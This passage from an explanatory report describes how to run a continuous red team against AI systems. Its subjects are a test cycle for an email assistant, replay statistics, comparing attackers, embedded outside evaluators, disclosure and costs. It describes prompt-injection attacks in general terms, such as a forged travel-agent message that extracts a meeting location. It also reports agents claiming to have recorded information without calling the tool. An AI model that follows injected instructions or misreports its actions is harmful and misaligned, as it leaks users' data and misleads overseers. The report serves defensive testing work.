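On a fixed budget, a model that costs more per request can still be the better choice for writing attacks if it needs fewer tries. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two attack-writing models, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per request as the other. They chose the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that was better more often. When the models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

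Measuring how much effort an attacker needs to succeed for the first time does not require knowing how the system is ordinarily used. The measure remains meaningful when attackers adapt, because it includes the effort of adapting. However, it gives only an upper bound on the effort needed, because a better attacker could succeed with less.

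## Running an opposing force over time

An estimate of how hard a system is to break goes out of date when the developer changes the system or attackers find better methods. Many organisations still test only intermittently. Bousetouane (2026) observes in *Human-on-the-Bridge* that a red team may find important weaknesses in one version of an AI agent without anyone applying the same pressure to the next version. A standing opposing force avoids this by repeating the same cycle for as long as the system is in use.

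### One cycle

For the email assistant, the cycle has seven steps:

1. The attackers, the developers and the control cell agree the brief, including the attempt budget and the definition of success.
2. The developers freeze the target. They save an exact copy of the model, its instructions, its filters and its permissions, and change none of these until the attacks end.
3. The attackers work against the frozen copy while the control cell keeps the logs.
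4. Attackers and defenders hold an after-action review and identify which defence should have stopped each successful attack.
5. The developers repair the weaknesses and check that the assistant still handles ordinary requests.
6. The control cell replays the old attacks against the repaired assistant.
7. The attackers start again on the repaired assistant and may change their methods.

The frozen copy has to include the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made this point at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testers who examine only the model may miss the effect of that software, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

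The review is harder when a weakness has no complete fix, as is common in AI systems. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording such a weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate entry within it, as software security does. "The assistant obeys instructions in forwarded mail" would be a class, and a forged message from a travel agent would be one entry. Blocking the forged message closes the entry but leaves the class open. For open classes, they advise adding layers of defence that make attacks harder, and designing the system so that its security does not depend on a perfect model.

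Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test just before release comes too late for some risks, because a company's own staff may have used the model for months by then. A developer could therefore run the whole cycle before staff start using a new model and again before release. Replaying old attacks takes little effort, so the developer could do that after every change.

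### Why replay is not enough

A replay sends the same messages however the assistant answers, so it turns an adaptive test back into a static one. The developers have also just studied every item on the list. Suppose the attacker got the meeting's location by posing as a travel agent. A filter that blocks the words "travel agent" would pass the replay, and so would a rule against sharing any location outside the company without the user's approval. A new attacker can pose as a hotel instead, which would get past the filter but not the rule.

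Replaying old attacks is still useful for catching repairs that did nothing and later changes that undo a repair, but it needs a baseline. Only 67% of Jain and colleagues' replays worked on the same models the attacks had originally beaten, so a team that replays 40 old successes should expect about 13 to fail even without a repair. If 27 of the 40 work again on the old assistant and two work on the repaired one, the repair probably caused the drop.

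Each attack also needs several replays, because one that still works 10% of the time will fail a single replay 90% of the time. It takes 29 replays to bring the chance of missing such an attack below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

The team should change the attacker before the fresh attack in the last step. If it uses the same model, memory and search method each time, the attacker may keep trying attacks the developers have already addressed. The team can change the base model, write new goals, and run one copy with its records of earlier rounds and another without them. The copy with records starts faster, but the other is less likely to repeat itself. The team should also keep some attackers out of the cycle for use in certification.

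### Comparing rounds when both sides have changed

Renewing the attacker makes scores hard to compare. Suppose an attacker reached 40 of 100 goals in the first round, and a stronger attacker reached 35 of 100 after the repairs. The repairs look almost useless, and a difference of five goals could easily be chance. To find out what changed, testers can run both attackers against both versions of the assistant:

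| | Old assistant | Repaired assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 10% |
| New attacker | 70% | 35% |

The repairs reduced the old attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points and the new attacker's by 35. The attacker's improvement hid nearly all of this. Changing the assistant first and then the attacker splits the total change into two parts:

35 − 40 = (10 − 40) + (35 − 10) = −30 + 25

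Changing the attacker first gives a slightly different split:

35 − 40 = (70 − 40) + (35 − 70) = 30 − 35

The two splits differ because the value of a repair depends on who is attacking. Testers should report all four rates so readers can see this. The new attacker's row is the better measure because the developers designed the repairs around the old attacker's results. With 100 goals per test, the 35-point drop has a margin of error of about 13 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain it.

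If the new attacker had succeeded 68% of the time against the repaired assistant, the repairs would have lowered its success rate by only two points, even though the old attacker's rate would still have fallen from 40% to 10%. A team that ran only the old attacker would have overestimated the repairs, which stopped little except already known attacks.

This comparison works only if all four tests use the same goals, budget and judge, and if the attackers run live. The testers also need to control what each attacker remembers. If the new attacker has records of what worked on the old assistant, its 70% will be too high and the repairs will look better than they are. To avoid this, the testers can start each attacker from the same saved copy in every test, with those records removed, and use goals that neither round has used.

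A team that rents its model from a supplier may lose the old version when the supplier retires it. The team can instead keep an open-weight model with a fixed set of defences as a permanent reference target. If a new attacker does much better than the last one against the reference target but no better against the product, the product has probably improved. This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, since an attacker can improve against one model more than another.

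### Owning, staffing and judging the unit

The opposing force should report to a manager who isn't responsible for the product's release date and who can take findings to someone with the power to delay the release. The control cell needs separate management, as Millennium Challenge 2002 showed. Attackers and developers can both propose changes to the rules, but the control cell should make them only between rounds and record the reasons. If safety requires a change in the middle of a round, the control cell should report results from before and after the change separately.

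Real attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or ordinary software, so Sinha and colleagues want AI specialists and security specialists on the same team. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that its red teams need their own rules and institutions. For the email assistant, a joint team seems clearly better, because a thief who wants the location will take it from either the model or the mail server. Sinha and colleagues also advise consulting experts in the harm being tested, such as psychologists, and supporting staff who have to read disturbing material.

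Developers rarely give enough information for outsiders to judge a team's skill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests, mentions "professional red-teamers". Without a stated standard, that could mean full-time specialists with years of experience or anyone who was paid. Even paid testers may be less creative and persistent than a determined criminal. A system card could give the testers' experience, hours, access and pay, and the number of planted weaknesses they found.

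Attack success rate is a poor way to judge the unit. It falls when developers fix weaknesses well, and a team that wants a high rate will choose easy goals. Planting weaknesses and checking whether the unit finds them is fairer. Managers can also count the weaknesses within the unit's brief that it missed and outsiders later reported. Paying a bonus for each new class of weakness would encourage more variety than paying for each successful attack.

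Every finding then needs a deadline and a person responsible for the repair. If the company decides to leave a weakness open, a named executive should sign that decision, and the next round should test whether the reasons for it still hold.

### In-house and outside forces

An in-house force can test unfinished models, read source code and repeat an attack within hours of a repair. But its members depend on the company for their jobs, and they may come to share the developers' assumptions. An outside force has more freedom to report bad news and can compare companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which allowed a comparison that no company's own team could have made.

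In late 2026, developers began trying to combine the two by bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give further terms. The table compares three of the arrangements:

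| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
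| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

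These evaluators mostly assess risks and review evidence, which is broader than an opposing force's work. The terms still matter for an opposing force because an outside attacker would face the same limits on what it could see and publish.

OpenAI's terms give evaluators more freedom to publish than its earlier contracts did. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), those contracts required outside testers to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the new pilots fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same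 criticism but considers the partners credible and their investigations valuable.

Apollo Research can't publish information from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Anthropic's arrangement gives broader access, but its first results show how much a company can withhold even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know they are relying heavily on METR's judgement, but they still can't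 check it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is the strongest, because neither better staffing nor stricter rules on friendships would remove it. A contract could help by fixing the access and the length of the engagement in advance, but only a law or a regulator could stop a company from declining to renew it.

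Money creates a similar dependence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's 2025 terms offered all outside testers compensation that did not depend on their results. That removes the most obvious incentive to please the client, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again.

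Giving outsiders access to a developer's secrets also gives thieves another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

Most developers would probably do best with an in-house force that runs every cycle and an outside one that certifies important releases. The outside force should be able to choose its own attacks and send its full findings to someone above the product's managers. In Transluce's pilot, for example, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

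### Publishing methods and findings

The case for publishing is that outsiders can't otherwise tell a strong test from a weak one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk and can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. For example, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. An attack success rate is similarly hard to interpret without the method behind it. Solaiman adds that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

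Publishing a detailed method can help criminals, and releasing a trained attacker's weights would give them a finished tool. Software companies usually delay publication until they have fixed the flaw. Delay works less well for AI because some weaknesses have no fix. Sinha and colleagues expect such weaknesses to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more organisations. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so waiting for a repair would not protect its users.

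Testers can publish much of the useful information with little risk, including the brief, the kind of search, the attempt budget, the judge's error rates and the classes of weakness they found. They can limit working attacks and attacker weights to the developer and other evaluators who need to check the result. Companies should also separate the risk of misuse from commercial secrecy, because the two call for different rules. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a different concern from helping criminals.

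### Legal duties and government testers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The tests must reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not specify how many attempts the attacker gets or require the attacker to adapt. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, also calls for qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched and found none. A developer could meet the Act's basic duty with a single round of tests, so keeping a standing opposing force goes further than the law clearly requires.

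Outside the EU, much depends on voluntary agreements. By signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Government institutes already do some of this work. Britain's AISI may be the closest thing to a permanent, government-run opposing force, since it repeatedly tests new models and has attacked companies' defences. OpenAI lists work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among its outside safety collaborations. A government team doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but unless a law gives it access, it needs the developer's cooperation to test models before release.

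### Costs and a minimum version

The largest published budget is in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That money is for building evaluation capacity in general, so it isn't an estimate of what an opposing force would cost. Outside work can be useful on a much smaller scale. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

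A small company can start with one person who did not build the defences and one developer who can repair them. A third person, perhaps from another team, can act as the control cell for a few hours per round. They need a one-page brief, a frozen copy of the product in a test environment, and 30 goals that a program can check, such as invented venue names planted in test calendars. An existing conversational attacker then makes 20 attempts at each goal. The attacker's operator reads every reported success and a sample of failures. The team then repairs what it can, replays the old attacks and runs a new attack with a different model.

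Running an old and a new attacker against both versions of the product would take at most 2,400 attempts (30 goals × 20 attempts × 4 pairings), or $120 at an assumed five cents each. Staff time would cost far more. The test could find serious weaknesses, but its results would be too rough to rule them out. Even if an attacker reached none of the 30 goals, its true success rate could still be almost 10%.

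Small teams may not need the most expensive model as their attacker. In Bousetouane's system, experts write traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules in advance, and software applies them to each new version. Over 23,500 conversation turns, the tests exposed failures in agents built on leading models, even when smaller models ran the tests. Some agents claimed to have recorded information without calling the tool for recording it, which a program can confirm from the log. Bousetouane's company makes the testing software, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence. The traps also become less effective over time, as any fixed list does, so a small team that reuses them should also write new ones for every round.
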